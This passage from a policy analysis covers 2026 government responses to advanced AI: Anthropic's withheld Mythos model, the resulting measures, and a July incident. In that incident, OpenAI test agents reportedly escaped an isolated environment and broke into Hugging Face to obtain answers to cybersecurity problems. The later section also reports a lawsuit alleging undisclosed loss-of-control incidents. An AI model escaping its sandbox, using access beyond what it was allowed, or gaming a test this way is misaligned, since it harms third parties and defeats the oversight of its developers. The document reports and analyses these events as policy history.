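Anthropic's decision to hold the model back probably made its warning more convincing, because the company was giving up sales, at least for a time. OpenAI had presented o3 as a product it would soon sell, so doubters could dismiss the test scores as advertising. Still, a company can also gain from saying its product is too dangerous to sell, and GZERO Media pointed out that few people had seen Mythos. Even the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency had not received access. But Anthropic's claims were easier to check than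 o3's results because Anthropic had reported specific flaws and the software's maintainers had fixed them.

The response also suggests a limit to the idea that new institutions quietly took over work that politicians had done in 2023, since an institution can test a model without deciding who may use it. The Commerce Department's testing centre had worked with Anthropic for almost two years and took part in the dispute over Fable 5, but cabinet members and the president made the main decisions.

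### Limits of the comparison

This is only one case, and the four differences appeared together, so their effects can't be separated. A dangerous model with no powerful potential victims might have had the same effect, as might a model that threatened banks but came from a company that released it at once. The concrete harm also can't be separated from the model's greater ability. o3 did not find thousands of unknown flaws in the world's main software, and o1 solved fewer than half of a set of hacking exercises in the safety institutes' 2024 tests. Governments may have started to react when the technology became dangerous enough, in which case their calm about o1 and o3 was at least partly reasonable.

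Because of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, some officials may have welcomed a chance to control the company. The Brennan Center raised the possibility that the quarrel influenced the export controls, which allies of the administration denied. Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence at the April meeting showed that the worry was about the financial system and unconnected with the quarrel. The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 is better evidence that the government had other concerns, because OpenAI had no such dispute with the Pentagon. The quarrel may explain why the measures against Anthropic were so harsh, but it does not explain why the government also wanted to examine other companies' models.

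Public opinion is harder to rule out as a cause. CSIS cited polls in which Americans overwhelmingly preferred federal regulation even if it slowed innovation. In Pew's surveys, general concern had held steady, but fears for jobs had grown, and data centres had become a local political issue. Trump might have faced pressure to regulate AI in 2026 without Mythos. But that pressure alone is unlikely to have produced an urgent meeting with bankers on 7 April and an order about cybersecurity.

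### The break-in at Hugging Face

A second case followed almost at once, between 9 and 13 July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. AI agents are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little human direction. OpenAI had given them difficult cybersecurity problems in what was supposed to be an isolated test environment. They got out and attacked Hugging Face to try to get the answers. Two models were involved, which early reports mistakenly described as two agents. California later put the number of agents at about 700.

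Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. Toner (2026), who by then led CSET, argued in Fortune that the case exposed a gap in policy. The White House had in effect begun to require tests before release, but developers also used their best models inside the company, where outsiders could not see what happened. According to Toner, no existing policy on the most capable models would have required OpenAI to tell even the government. If so, the requirement in California's SB 53 to report serious incidents did not cover this one.

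Members of Congress responded within two days. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran had proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down an out-of-control model. In 2024, Lieu had wanted to know what harm a law would prevent, and the incident gave him an example. Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits. The White House said the president's technology adviser was monitoring the situation.

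Attention and proposals did not quickly lead to a law. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had passed over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). State officials went further. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September.

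Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California wants a court to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from them and pay a $2,500 penalty for each proven violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

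These are claims for a court to decide. The lawsuit is another example of officials using general powers they already had. Bonta relied on California's law against unfair business practices and its rules on public nuisances, neither of which was written for AI.

By early December, federal proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three congressional plans for a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. One would require a licence for every advanced model before release. None would override stronger state laws, although many in Congress had wanted to do so only months earlier. A White House group called the SI Force told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The break-in can't account for all of this, since Mythos, the summer's disputes and a changing public mood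 came before it or alongside it.

### Mathematics and encryption

The autumn's mathematical results are a closer match to o3, because they also showed a great advance in reasoning without obviously harming anyone. Live Science reported that in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Neither result appears to have led to a hearing, a bill or an order. Both were far beyond anything o3 could do, so a larger advance does not by itself lead to a political response.

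Officials reacted differently when AI raised fears about encryption, which depends on mathematical problems too hard for an attacker to solve. Hashim and colleagues reported that at the start of December, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, the NSA called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards. Protecting the government's secret communications is one of the agency's main jobs.
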